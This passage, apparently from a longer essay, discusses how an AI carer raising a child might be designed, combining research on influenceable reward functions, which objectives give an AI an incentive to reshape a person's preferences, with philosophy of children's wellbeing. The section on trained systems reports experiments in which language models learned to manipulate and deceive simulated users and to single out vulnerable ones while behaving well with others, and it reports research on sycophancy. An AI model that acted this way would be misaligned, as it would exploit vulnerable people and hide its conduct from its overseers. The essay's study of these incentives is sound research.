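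People whose upbringing was demanding may be especially inclined to approve of it later. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research which found that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their preferences were weak to begin with, and that past investment makes them persist with failing projects. Ana would not have chosen the violin herself, but after thousands of hours of practice she would have a strong motive to think they were worthwhile.

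### A decision process in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action a in the world's current state s, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function gives the step a number, R(s, a, s′). The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

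In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change the person as well as the world:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same step can now score well under θ and badly under θ′. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach.

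In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to be shown them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to be shown them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and most people will side with Bob as he is now. But the mathematics doesn't justify that choice, because a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, the same equations may describe a teacher who turns a boy who hates books into a keen reader.

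An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with the system doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which differ only in who judges each step. In the table, r(t, θ) is the reward for what happens at step t as judged by someone in state θ, and n marks the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Who judges Ana's fifth birthday |
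|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Ana at five |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Ana at three, when the carer starts work |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θₙ) | Ana as an adult |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*) | A judge whom the developers choose, such as a fully informed Ana |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This seems fair to the person at every age, and recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it. But a system can score higher by making the person easier to please. For example, if Bob hates conspiracy theories, showing them to him scores −100 the first time. It also makes him like them, so every later showing scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third showing, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will show them to him.

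Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in Theorem 1, for finite deterministic processes in which the person has two possible reward functions and can change from one to the other but not back. Suppose that after the change some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy brings the change about, because the reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating. If turning Ana into a child who prefers videos loses 20 points because she protests, and she then scores half a point a day more than she would have with her friends, the gain makes up for the loss after 40 days. The one-way condition fits childhood fairly well, since nobody can go back and grow up differently.

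Planning further ahead is a remedy for a carer that aims only at the next few minutes of calm. It also helps with clickbait, which gets a website more clicks today but loses its readers' trust later. But planning further ahead also gives a system more time to benefit from changing the person, so no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence them.

Initial reward can lock Ana into her initial preferences, even though it seems to remove the motive for changing her, because her later judgements do not count. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would push him back whenever he recovered. A carer with this objective would likewise hold a ten-year-old to the wishes of a toddler. Even without this objective, AI systems tend to lag behind people's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of conversation in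 which life events changed what users wanted, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain.

A system that optimizes initial reward can even influence people away from their original preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

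Final reward formalizes the idea of "you'll thank me later". It lets the person judge after she has seen how things turned out, but it ignores her earlier selves' preferences, so the system gains by making her final self easy to satisfy. Converting Bob is then the best policy even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A system could learn to win them over by flattery or by hiding information.

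Under privileged reward, developers choose one judge and keep the same one throughout. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category, and Railton's adviser would fit too. The objective is sound if the developers choose well, but they need a moral argument for their choice. Even then, the system may change the person into someone who disagrees with the chosen judge, as it does with Derek.

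Three of the remaining objectives are meant to limit the system's influence on the person. Natural shifts reward uses the judgements she would have developed without the system, so it does not aim to help her develop better ones. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from that natural development, which often leaves the system with little it can do. Myopic reward counts only the current step, which does not rule out clickbait, because clickbait is rewarded within one step.

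The last objective, ParetoUD, is a unanimity rule. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as the system's doing nothing. If EU(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ, this means that

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(do nothing, θ) for every reachable θ

The system then chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every judge and better according to at least one. The rule allows a tutor or therapist to change a person, provided that none of her possible selves would judge that she would have been better off without the system. Carroll and colleagues admit that this rule is very cautious. Where the possible selves disagree sharply, as the two Bobs do, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

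### Three adults judge Ana's childhood

Suppose researchers could meet the three women Ana might become and ask each to score all three routines out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Routine | Adult raised by Soothing | Adult raised by Play | Adult raised by Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Play | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Training | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Each woman prefers her own upbringing, so the choice is normatively ambiguous. Letting one of them judge amounts to choosing her routine. Adding up the scores doesn't settle it either, because Play and Training both total 17, and giving the three women equal weight is itself a moral decision.

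A carer that maximises final reward considers only how each woman rates the upbringing she actually had. It compares 8, 8 and 9, and chooses Training. It ignores the other two women's scores for Training, 3 and 5, because neither woman will exist if it chooses Training. Training wins because the woman it produces rates her own upbringing highest, but she may do so for reasons that have little to do with how good her childhood was, such as a tendency to score generously. If every woman gave her favourite routine a 10, the three would tie.

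Harman describes a case that counts against trusting this kind of enthusiasm. Mary is barely coping with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the baby anyway, she would love it and couldn't bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be mildly glad that she had been sensible. She would be more intensely glad of the worse choice because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does. Developers who built a carer to maximise Ana's eventual gratitude would make a similar mistake by treating the strength of her later feelings as a measure of how good the choice was.

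ParetoUD avoids this problem, but its results depend on what "doing nothing" means. It might mean leaving Ana with the routine her parents would otherwise follow. If that is Play, switching to Training lowers the score of the woman raised by Play from 8 to 5, and switching to Soothing lowers it to 3. The same happens from any other starting point, since the woman raised by the abandoned routine always objects. No change has unanimous support, so the carer has to keep whatever routine it finds, even if that is six hours of videos a day.

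Doing nothing could also mean leaving Ana with nobody to feed her or stop her from running into the road. That would harm a three-year-old, and any woman she might become would presumably rate all three routines above it. All three would then pass the rule, whereas the other reading forbids every change. Pareto efficiency doesn't narrow the choice, because each routine is the favourite of some woman she might become. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in some settings, and they recommend extra caution about influence there. That is good advice for a music app, but Ana's carer still has to act, because she needs to be fed.

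Unanimity is more useful for decisions that do not shape the person who later judges them. The three women would probably all be glad that someone had vaccinated them, brushed their teeth and taught them to read, whatever they thought of the violin. They would probably also regret the alternatives, so these decisions pass Howard's test as well. Later preferences can therefore guide much of ordinary care, but they are least helpful in choosing the kind of person a child will become.

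Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that AI systems might learn to help people as people help one another, in ways that most of them find acceptable and without a general theory of changing selves. That is plausible, although people still disagree about which trade-offs are acceptable with children.

### Limits on how a carer may change a child

Researchers have since tried to say which changes in preferences are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that leave people with well-formed preferences, from changes that a system might reasonably ignore, and argues that developers must know what caused a change before they can classify it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) adds that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence in practice. Some cases are fairly clear. Ana learns something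 if she discovers at the pool that she loves swimming, but a child who wants videos because the carer never offered anything else hasn't learned anything.

*Constructive Alignment* makes the most detailed proposal. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and it treats influence on preferences as natural and expected. It proposes that a system maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five limits on how it may change her. The system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments or worsen the factual errors behind her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The other two limits, reflective endorsement and bounded influence, matter most for the choice between Ana's routines.

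Reflective endorsement requires that the person, judging by her preferences at the end of the process, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. It has a milder form of the weakness that final reward has. All three adult Anas prefer the upbringing they had, so the requirement rules out none of the routines. It is still worth having because it would rule out an upbringing that the resulting adult hated, and complaints are informative.

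Bounded influence caps how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where a reference policy would have taken them. In education, the reference could be a human tutor rather than no intervention. The obvious equivalent for Ana is a good human carer, which is a better reference than an empty house. But the result depends on the choice of reference and the size of the cap. If the reference is Play, and the distance between two women is the sum of the differences between their scores, the woman raised by Training is 9 points from the woman raised by Play, and the woman raised by Soothing is 10. A cap of 9 would allow Training but forbid Soothing, and a cap of 8 would forbid both.

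*Constructive Alignment* presents the limits it proposes as a starting point and does not specify the reference policy, the measure of distance or the size of the caps. It also concedes that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. It suggests that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, which seems right, and few systems would have more influence than one that brought up a child.

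### Do trained systems learn to influence people?

Language models have acted on influence incentives in experiments. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to maximise feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem hard to detect. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting after training on simulated users' satisfaction. A small child would presumably be among the vulnerable users, and a developer who tested the system only with adults might see nothing wrong.

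Real people do reward some of this behaviour. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a model more, and clearly preferred it, when it affirmed what they already believed about themselves.

Newer work disputes how much preference training is to blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several openly available models and concluded that most of it arises before preference training, when models learn from large amounts of text and then from example answers that developers have selected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement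 was appropriate.

These results are compatible with those of Williams and Carroll, who trained models on their users' approval rather than on a fixed set of ratings. An AI carer that kept learning from Ana's reactions would be closer to their set-up. Still, their users were simulated, and winning someone's approval in a conversation is much easier than changing what she values over fifteen years. Their experiments make it credible that a carer trained on approval would learn to seek it by bad means, but they don't show how far it could change a child's values.

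## Which things are good for a child, and does childhood count as much as adulthood?

An adviser who cared equally about every stage of Ana's life would have to know what is good for her at three. Several philosophers have tried to list what is good for children. Their lists name things a child should actually have or do, unlike Martha Nussbaum's better-known list of capabilities.

In *Children*, the philosopher Samantha Brennan complains that philosophers who write about children mostly write about the adults they will become. She thinks parents do the same when they ask whether a form of discipline works in the long run but not how it affects the child now. Skelton discusses her list of things that are good for children alongside those of two other philosophers, Colin Macleod and Anna Alexandrova.

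| | Brennan | Macleod | Alexandrova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and discovery | Unstructured, imaginative play; time outdoors | Adventure | Curiosity, exploration and spontaneity |
| Relationships | Other children and adults; physical affection | A secure and loving family | Emotional security |
| Feelings | Bodily pleasure; emotional wellbeing | Fun, amusement and pleasure | Pleasure, happiness and awe |
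| The body | Sport, physical activity and health | Using physical abilities | Learning to use one's body |
| Art | Music and art | Aesthetic exploration | No separate entry |
| Thought and choice | No separate entry | Using cognitive and moral abilities | Learning to reason and make decisions |
| Contribution | Helping at home and in the community | No separate entry | No separate entry |

On all three accounts, it is good for a child to play or explore, have people she is close to, enjoy herself and use her body. The gaps in the table matter less than they seem, because Alexandrova accepts many of Brennan's goods and imaginative play involves plenty of thought.

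The accounts disagree mainly about how much a child's good depends on her future. Brennan's goods do not get their value from what they do for the later adult, and Macleod holds that such goods can be valuable even when they are "developmentally inert". Half of Alexandrova's account, by contrast, concerns abilities that should equip the child for a successful life. Ana's violin practice might count towards that half. But Alexandrova also wants children to be curious and spontaneous now, and long hours of scales would leave little time for that.

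Macleod adds that a valuable childhood includes some frustration, difficulty and even pain, because children need challenges to use their abilities. On his view, the falls and quarrels in Play help make it good, and Soothing would spare Ana too much.

Skelton's *Children and Well-Being* describes two further lists. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift name physical, cognitive, emotional and moral interests, plus an interest in enjoying childhood. David Wendler's list has biological needs, good experiences, meaningful relationships and the child's own hopes and projects, so an objective list can include what a child wants. Wendler also thinks a child can have a better life story without being better off, for instance by contributing to a valuable human achievement. An eight-year-old who plays a concerto beautifully but cries before every lesson may have an admirable life that is not going well for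 her.

### Does the child have to enjoy it?

On an objective list theory, a friendship can be good for a girl even if she gets no enjoyment from it. Some philosophers find this hard to believe, and they hold that the friendship is good for her only if she enjoys it.

Richard Kraut's developmentalism holds that a person flourishes when she has, develops and enjoys using her powers, whether cognitive, emotional, sensory, social or physical. On this view, a baby who delights in shaking a rattle and a surgeon who enjoys a difficult operation are both doing well, though they are using different powers. Neither pleasure nor development is good in itself without the other. So violin practice would be good for Ana if she enjoyed getting better at it, and at most useful to her if she hated it.

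Skelton's hybrid theory has the same structure but names activities instead of powers. Skelton uses "intellectual activity" to mean striving and growth, including drawing and asking questions, rather than passively taking in facts. Play is something a child does for its own sake, such as swinging on a swing. Friendships with other children count even if they are short and depend largely on what the parents arrange. The child also needs a close bond with an adult who deeply wants to love and guide her for her own sake. An AI carer without this desire could keep Ana fed and calm but could not supply this good itself, so it would have to make sure somebody else did.

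To argue that happiness is necessary, Skelton imagines a girl who loves ice hockey and works hard at it. She becomes skilled and earns a place on the top team, but then she stops enjoying the game and feels nothing when she plays. Skelton thinks she was doing well until then and no longer is. If he urged her to continue for her own good, he would try to help her enjoy hockey again. If he knew that she never would, he could appeal only to reasons other than her own good, such as her teammates' reliance on her.

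An objective list theorist can accept most of this. Happiness is on nearly every list, so the hockey player has lost something important and is worse off than before. It is harder to say whether she has any wellbeing left. One could compare her with a girl who feels equally flat but has no team, skills or friends. If the hockey player is even slightly better off, happiness is not necessary for wellbeing. Skelton sees little basis for saying that she is merely doing less well than before, but this comparison may provide one.

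The opposite objection is that happiness or learning alone seems good. Skelton's examples are a child's joy in the warmth of the sun on her face and a stimulating relationship with a teacher that a child happens not to enjoy. He grants that a child who merely enjoys a sweet drink is slightly better off, and he suggests that learning or friendship without happiness might also count for a little. He admits that this makes his theory hard to tell from an objective list theory, since the items on a list need not all have the same value. Although he defends the hybrid theory, he allows that an objective list theory may turn out to be the most promising one for children.

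The concession does help answer an objection from Roger Crisp, a philosopher who defends hedonism. He finds it mysterious that a worthwhile activity should count for nothing without happiness and for a great deal with it. Skelton replies that the theory captures common intuitions and combines things that seem desirable separately. The combination is less mysterious if happiness and worthwhile activity each have some value on their own.

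Skelton also doubts that Kraut's theory gives enough weight to the child's own response. He reads Kraut as treating pleasure as a sensation, and a child might have that sensation without caring about it. Skelton prefers satisfaction, which involves some endorsement of how things are going, though he suggests that pleasure may be the right attitude for babies.

### Whose list is it, and does it apply to adults?

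Sumner objects to theories of this kind because somebody has to decide which activities are worthy. A list drawn up by philosophers might just describe the childhood that they and their friends wanted for their own children. Skelton replies that Sumner's method has the same problem, because Sumner also tests theories of wellbeing against common beliefs. Sumner would presumably guard against bias by consulting a broad range of views, reflecting on them and asking experts, and defenders of a list can do the same.

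This reply shows that lists are no worse off than Sumner's own theory, but it doesn't show that anyone has done the consulting. General headings are the least open to the charge. A girl who spends her days herding goats with her cousins could have play, close relationships and plenty to think about, though her childhood looks nothing like one in a Canadian suburb. Organised sport and freedom from economic responsibility are more open to it. But general headings give a carer less guidance, since it can't tell from "play" whether to allow tree climbing.

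Another dispute is whether children and adults need different theories of wellbeing. Aristotle thought that a boy could not be happy, because happiness requires virtuous activity and he is too young for it. On his view, people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton rejects the assumption that there is only one way to do well, and suspects that philosophers' demand for a single theory has led them to overlook how wellbeing might change with age. Theories of adult wellbeing often treat life plans and autonomy as central, and young children lack both.

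Cormier and Rossi (2019), in *Is children's wellbeing different from adults' wellbeing?*, defend generalism, the view that a single theory of wellbeing applies to both children and adults, against the main objections. Eden Lin goes further in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), arguing that one theory is true of every being whose life can go well or badly. He denies that the variety of such beings counts against this view. If he is right, a theory that seems to work for adults but fails for toddlers is false for adults too, which rules out many existing theories.

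Some of the evidence for separate theories for children and adults is also compatible with a single theory. Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars*, points out that the ultimate good could be the same at every age while the means to it differ. If that good were happiness, adults might need freedom to get it, while children might need adults to control them. Kraut's theory also lets the details change with age. Skelton has shown that many theories designed for adults don't fit Ana, but that doesn't show that no theory could fit both her and her mother.

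A developer who adopted separate theories of wellbeing for children and adults would have to decide when the carer should switch from one to the other. The nature of a person's wellbeing doesn't change suddenly at a particular age, so the carer would need to phase in goods such as autonomy gradually. Its instructions would then look much like a single theory with weights that vary by age.

### A child who will not grow up

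Suppose that Ben, aged four, has an incurable illness and will die before he is nine. His carers can take him to the beach with his sister or give him extra reading lessons, which he finds dull. A day at the beach is clearly good for him, so childhood must matter as more than preparation for adulthood. If it mattered only as preparation, neither the beach nor the lessons would make his life go better, because he will have no adulthood to improve.

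The philosopher Loren Lomasky comes close to the preparation view when he makes a child's present good depend on the child's "status as a prospective project pursuer". Gheaus (2015), in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, points out that such a view implies that, for healthy children, a successful adulthood could easily make up for a tedious or stressful childhood, provided the same things caused both the misery and the success.

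A defender could make an exception for Ben and say that childhood counts in itself when no adulthood will follow. But Ana might spend the same afternoon digging on the same beach, and it's hard to believe that the afternoon is good in itself for Ben but only useful to her. The defender could also admit only that pain is bad at any age, but that would explain why Ben needs morphine and not why he should go to the beach.

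Skelton observes that few philosophers defend the preparation view outright, though some theories imply it. Ben's case refutes it. Tomlin adds that a childhood that ends tragically early need not have been bad. These points don't settle how much childhood counts when a long adulthood follows.

Michael Slote argues that childhood counts for less than adulthood. He divides life into childhood, the prime of life and old age, and claims that people take the typical successes and misfortunes of childhood less seriously when they judge a whole life. His examples include earning scout badges and captaining a school team. He also imagines a successful statesman who turns out to have had a miserable childhood. Slote thinks people would still regard the man's life as fortunate unless his childhood had embittered him later.

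Skelton gives the counterexample of Katie Ledecky, who won Olympic gold in the 800-metre freestyle in 2012, when she was 15. Slote counts her as a child, but her victory seems to contribute as much to her life as the same victory would have at 25. Slote could answer that Olympic medals are not typical of childhood, but close friendships and bonds with grandparents are. These don't seem to matter less because they came early, and they might even make up for a lonely adulthood. Where a childhood success does count for less, Skelton suggests this may be because the child put less thought, choice and effort into it than an adult would have, and not because of the child's age.

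The statesman's case also has a simpler explanation. He had perhaps 15 bad years and 50 good ones, so someone who counted every year equally would still call his life good on the whole. His biographers may, in addition, be judging how impressive his career was rather than how well his life went for him.

David Velleman's theory raises a different difficulty. He argues that a cow can do well or badly at particular moments, but that its life as a whole cannot go well or badly for it. On his view, nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it, and a cow cannot care about its life as a whole because it cannot conceive of itself as persisting through a series of good and bad times. Velleman does not apply this to children, but Skelton points out that it seems to apply to young ones. If so, an afternoon at the beach could be good for Ben, but his four years of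 life, taken as a whole, could not be.

Velleman denies that wellbeing is just a sum of moments for people who can care about their lives as a whole. He compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage, followed by either divorce and a happy second marriage or happiness in the same marriage. Even if the moments in each life add up to the same total, he thinks the life without the divorce is better because the later happiness redeems the struggle. He also thinks any way of adding up a cow's moments would be arbitrary because it would not reflect how things matter to the cow.

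If the same is true of Ana, a carer has no total to compare across her early years. Skelton replies that people judge such totals all the time. When they say that a child soldier had a terrible childhood, or that the pandemic lockdowns made children's lives go worse, they don't seem to mean only that there were some bad moments. Adding up the moments isn't arbitrary, though it might be the wrong method, since how evenly the good ones are spread may also matter. Skelton also questions Velleman's requirement, because something might be good for a child by helping her flourish or develop, whether or not she can care about it.

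The carer needs these totals to be meaningful, and Skelton's case that they are is persuasive. A baby who is in pain for a year is surely worse off over that year than one who is in pain for a minute, even though neither can think about a year.

### Are some goods available only to children?

Brighouse and Swift believe some goods have value only in childhood, or are much easier to enjoy then. As examples, they suggest innocence about sex and a steady sense of being carefree, which they would consider a flaw in most adults. They also think spontaneous joy and surprise become harder to feel with age.

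Gheaus argues instead that the goods of childhood are good for adults too, but harder for them to get. An adult can lose herself in play, but a child does so far more easily. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus 2015) explains that growing up brings self-control and the ability to carry out plans, but that most people lose some imagination, curiosity and mental flexibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* reports a similar view from Gareth Matthews, who thought that children are better at learning a second language than they will be as adults, and more likely to paint a worthwhile picture or ask an interesting philosophical question.

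Sarah Hannan disputes the value of innocence and carefreeness. A child who knows nothing about sex is more vulnerable to abuse, and one who is carefree about schoolwork may not understand how this will harm her. Skelton answers that a good can keep its value as part of something bad, as the pleasure of heavy drinking does despite the hangover. But he would rather not claim that any goods are special to childhood. He thinks carefreeness is valuable mostly because it helps a child enjoy play and friendship, and he worries that such claims may rest on parochial ideas about childhood. Ben's trip to the beach can be good in itself whether or not adults enjoy beaches just as much.

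Skelton is right that the case against the preparation view does not need special goods. These goods matter to a carer because of timing. If Ana could play just as happily at thirty, her carer could put play off until she had learned the violin. Gheaus thinks more play in adulthood wouldn't fully make up for the loss, because adults find such goods harder to enjoy and because play gives children knowledge and skills they need later.

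Hannan also makes the much bolder claim that childhood is bad for children on balance. Children are poor at working out how to get what they want, they have no settled values, adults control nearly everything they do, and they are extremely vulnerable. Hannan holds that these evils outweigh whatever goods they enjoy.

Skelton responds with the example of a boy playing a game he and a friend invented. The sun is warm, his parents are watching, and the boys sometimes stop to discuss how the Easter Bunny manages his deliveries. The boy can't make his own lunch or decide when to go to bed, but his life seems to be going well. Skelton regards Hannan's evils mainly as threats to wellbeing, much like an incompetent government. He concedes that her description fits infants better, since they cry a lot, get nappy rash and can do almost nothing for themselves. Hannan could insist that the boy is badly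 off because his happiness depends entirely on other people. This dependence makes his situation fragile, which is a good reason to protect him, but he can still be having a good afternoon.

### Saplings or caterpillars?

Tomlin tests whether childhood is worse than adulthood with two imaginary pills. Erin takes one that prevents her from growing up, and at 55 she is still a child in body and mind, though people look after her well. Dane takes one that makes him a man in body and mind at the age of six. Tomlin feels that both have been harmed, so Erin's case suggests that adulthood is better, while Dane's suggests the opposite.

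The obvious solution is that a life should contain some childhood and some adulthood. Tomlin finds this attractive but suspicious, because it would be remarkable if the natural length of childhood happened to be ideal. He asks whether, if people were adults for their whole lives, anyone would give them a pill that reduced them to a child's abilities for their last ten years. We spend billions fighting illnesses that do something similar. The comparison isn't quite fair to childhood, however, because the person who took the pill would be losing abilities, while a child is gaining them.

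Tomlin then argues that the answer depends on whether one standard of wellbeing applies to both stages. If it does, he thinks children are like saplings, which he stipulates are inferior versions of trees. An adult controlled as completely as a toddler would have a bad life, however playful she was. Small children also spend much of their time crying, often about things that don't matter. Tomlin mentions one boy who cried because his parents told him his blue dinosaur was blue. Gheaus stresses how intensely children enjoy things, but Tomlin replies that if their tears don't show deep misery, their laughter may not show deep happiness either.

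If different standards apply, children are more like caterpillars, which turn into a different kind of creature. Tomlin leans towards this view. He argues that a change can make someone better or worse off only if the same account of wellbeing applies to her before and after. Neither pill would then harm anyone merely by making them an adult or keeping them a child. He suggests it would still be wrong to give Erin her pill, because getting better at things is part of a good childhood, so a child who never develops has a bad childhood.

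This means there may be no common scale for trading a better childhood against a better adulthood. But a carer can still compare Ana's childhood under Play with her childhood under Training by the standards for children, and the two adulthoods by the standards for adults. If one routine is better at both stages, the carer doesn't need to weigh one stage against the other. If each routine is better at a different stage, someone has to decide how much a gain in childhood counts against a loss in adulthood.

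### Trading childhood against adulthood

Gheaus, in *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, lists the weighing of childhood goods against adult goods among the difficult questions about what adults owe to children. Some invented scores show what depends on the answer. Suppose that Play gives Ana a wellbeing of 7 out of 10 in childhood and 8 in adulthood, and that Training gives her 4 and 9. Let w be the weight of childhood, so that adulthood has the weight 1 − w. Her life as a whole then scores

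Play: 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w

Training: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Training is better if 9 − 5w is greater than 8 − w, which is true only when w is below one quarter. The next table applies several ways of choosing w. Where the lengths of childhood and adulthood matter, it assumes that Ana is three and will live to 78, so she has 15 more years of childhood and 60 years of adulthood.

| How much childhood counts | w | Play | Training |
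|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, except as preparation | 0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Each year counts half as much as an adult year | 0.11 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Each year counts the same as an adult year | 0.20 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| The two stages count equally | 0.50 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Childhood is all there will be | 1 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

"Childhood counts as much as adulthood" could describe either the third row or the fourth, and a different routine wins in each. Skelton's arguments against Slote support the third row, since Skelton denies that a good matters less simply because it comes early. So someone could reject Slote's discount completely and still choose Training. Play wins only if each year of childhood counts at least a third more than an adult year. Adding that extra weight because of special goods would count them twice if the score of 7 already includes them.

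The scores also hold only if Training works. Training makes a bad childhood nearly certain, but it may not lead to a musical career. Suppose that a failed musician's adulthood scores only 7. With w at 0.2, Training needs an expected adult score above 8.75 to beat Play, so it has to succeed more than seven times in eight, a higher rate than most violin teachers would promise.

A weighted average also leaves out the order of good and bad times and how evenly they are spread. Brennan notes that people like stories in which a life starts badly and improves, and on Velleman's theory, Training could count for more because its struggle ends in success. Skelton doubts that such stories matter much even to adolescents, who benefit from trying things and dropping them. If the aim is instead to avoid any long bad period in a life, Play has a clear advantage, because its lower score is 7 and Training's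 is 4.

Real choices between childhood and adulthood may be less stark. In Gheaus's example, some early education programmes teach reading and arithmetic sooner to prepare children for competition, while others delay formal schooling until six or seven and put more emphasis on children enjoying learning. She observes that the later start might also be better for the future adults, in which case nobody would have to choose between the two stages.

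### What a list leaves the designer to decide

A developer who gave an AI carer Brennan's list would still have to decide how much each item counts. Treating them equally is not neutral, because the result depends on how the list is divided. Four of Brennan's ten entries mainly concern the body (physical affection, physical activity and sport, bodily pleasure, and health), so equal weights would give the body 40 per cent of Ana's wellbeing. Under Skelton's theory, which has only three entries, play would get a third.

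The developer also needs thresholds. A child with no friends badly needs one, but a child with six may gain little from a seventh. Macleod's goods need an upper limit too, since a childhood should contain some frustration, but more is not always better. Gheaus argues that adults' authority over children is legitimate only if they give children "adequate access" to the special goods of childhood. That sets a minimum in principle, but the developer would still have to specify how many hours of free play are adequate.

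Finally, someone has to decide whether more of one good can make up for less of another. Suppose Training gives Ana 9 for music and 1 for friendship, while Play gives her 5 for each. A carer that added the scores would get 10 for both options and be indifferent. A carer that multiplied them would get 9 for Training and 25 for Play, so it would choose Play, as would one that looked only at the lowest score. All three rules are compatible with the claim that music and friendship are good for children.

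Under the hybrid theory, the carer also has to know what the child is enjoying. If Ana happily watches television for an hour and then spends a miserable hour practising the violin, she has had some enjoyment and done something worthwhile, but she has not enjoyed doing something worthwhile. A carer that kept separate totals for the two would count this as a good afternoon. Similarly, Skelton describes a child who is happy because she believes that her classmates love her, when in fact they mock her behind her back. A carer could not tell from her smiles whether her belief was true.

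Skelton expects the rival theories, including hedonism, to recommend much the same things in practice. That agreement is enough to rule out a childhood spent mostly watching videos, but it helps parents less when their daughter loves the violin and wants to practise for two hours a day instead of seeing her friends.

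## What does the capability approach ask of those who raise children?

Parents whose daughter would rather practise the violin than see her friends could try to make both possible and let her choose. The capability approach recommends roughly this for adults. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it from about 1980 to judge how well people's lives are going, and Martha Nussbaum later turned it into a theory of what governments owe their citizens. Both wrote mainly about adults, so applying their ideas to a three-year-old takes some work.

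### A bicycle, a road and a disability

Suppose Mia, who is eight, gets a bicycle from her grandparents. The bicycle is a resource, cycling to her friend's house is a functioning, and a real opportunity to cycle there is a capability. Whether the bicycle gives her that opportunity depends on what Sen calls conversion factors, the conditions that let a person turn a resource into a functioning. Some are facts about Mia, such as whether she can balance. Others are facts about her surroundings, such as whether the only route is a main road full of lorries. Social norms matter too. Schweiger and Graf (2015), in *Social Justice for Children*, point out that a woman may own a bicycle and know how to ride it, yet have no real option of cycling if custom forbids it.

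Now suppose that Mia cannot use her legs. An ordinary bicycle gives her no transport, however good the road is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* adds that someone like her might happen to find the bicycle delightful and would still lack transport. Someone who counted resources would say Mia was as well off as any other girl with a bicycle, and someone who measured delight might say she was better off. Looking at what she can actually do avoids both mistakes and shows what would help. A hand-pedalled tricycle would probably cost more than her friend's bicycle and give her about the same freedom, as long as someone also dealt with the lorries on the road.

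A girl who could cycle but prefers to walk has the capability without the functioning. Sen makes the same point about food. A person who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat. A government that aims at capabilities can feed the starving and leave the fasting alone, which is much of the approach's appeal.

### Contented with too little

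Sen accepts that happiness matters and counts it as one functioning among others. He objects to using satisfaction as the only measure because people adjust to what they can expect. Beggars, landless labourers and overworked servants, he argues, come to terms with their lives because they have to, so their deprivation hardly shows in what they want or how they feel. Preferences formed this way are adaptive, and the old clown's approval of his broken legs may have been adaptive too.

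*Educating for Autonomy* (Ferracioli and Terlazzo, 2014) discusses one of Nussbaum's examples, a survey in Calcutta after the Great Bengal Famine in which widows and widowers rated their own health. The two groups were in similar health, but the men tended to rate themselves as much worse off. The women had apparently grown used to their condition and, Ferracioli and Terlazzo suggest, also saw themselves as less deserving of food. A government that relied on these answers would have sent more help to the men.

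The example is convincing because it compares two groups. A carer looking at one contented child has no one to compare her with, and the child may never have hoped for anything better, so there may be no lost hope to discover. If Ana has watched videos every afternoon since she was one, her liking for them could be an adaptive preference, or she could just like videos. Her carer can't tell which without an independent view of what a three-year-old ought to have.

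### Who writes the list?

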